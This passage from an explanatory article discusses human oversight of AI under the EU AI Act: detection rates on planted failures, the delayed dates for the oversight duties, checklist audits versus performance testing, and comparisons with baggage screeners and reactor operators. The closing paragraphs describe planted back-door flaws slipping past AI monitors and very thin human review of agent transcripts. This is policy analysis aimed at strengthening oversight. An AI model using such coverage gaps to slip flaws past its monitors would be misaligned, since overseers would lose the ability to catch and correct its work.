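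The results are a poor basis for disciplining individual nurses, though. If a nurse sees ten planted failures a year and catches six, the 95% interval for her detection rate runs from about 31% to 83%. The hospital can pool the results to judge the review process, but it can't fairly use them to rank its nurses.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override or stop it, and remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls "automation bias". Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

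These duties have not started yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, education and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear.

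Neither article sets a minimum detection rate. Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how organisations should maintain overseers' competence once AI does the routine work, or how they should verify that competence for periods when the AI is unavailable. Being aware of automation bias is also a weak substitute for detecting errors. Most people in Vicente and Matute's last experiment knew that the AI made errors, but those errors still misled them.

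Standards could fill the gap. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies more time, and that companies that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the matching duties under the Act. If a standard required only training certificates, companies would therefore need only those in practice.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to assess human oversight. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that someone has told the overseer about over-reliance and that there is a stop button. Or the organisation could test whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The paper suggests combining the two, since testing takes money and expertise, and results from one workplace may not apply to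 another.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists ways to verify compliance with Article 14, one of which is to confirm that a person can take control of the system at any time. This check doesn't show whether reviewers catch failures. The colleague who approved all 400 recommendations would pass it, because she could have overridden any of them.

The EU already asks more of baggage screeners, who can be sent back for training if they detect too few planted threats. American rules for nuclear reactor operators, which Gan and Gan describe, also test performance. Every licensed operator takes an operating test each year and practises specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. To stay active, an operator must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before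 resuming. These rules don't set a detection rate for AI errors, but they require more than a licence and a control-room job as evidence that an operator can handle a rare failure.

Some people want similar tests for AI oversight. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola argues that American states that require human review should also test whether officials can detect a system's failures after long exposure to it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that policymakers measure what share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, get past both AI monitors and human reviewers.

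That measure would also count flaws that no person ever looked at. In one of the paper's estimates, AI agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and people review roughly 50 of them (0.00005% to 0.0001%). Unless the monitors picked out the flawed transcripts, reviewers would miss almost all the flaws even if they caught every one they saw.
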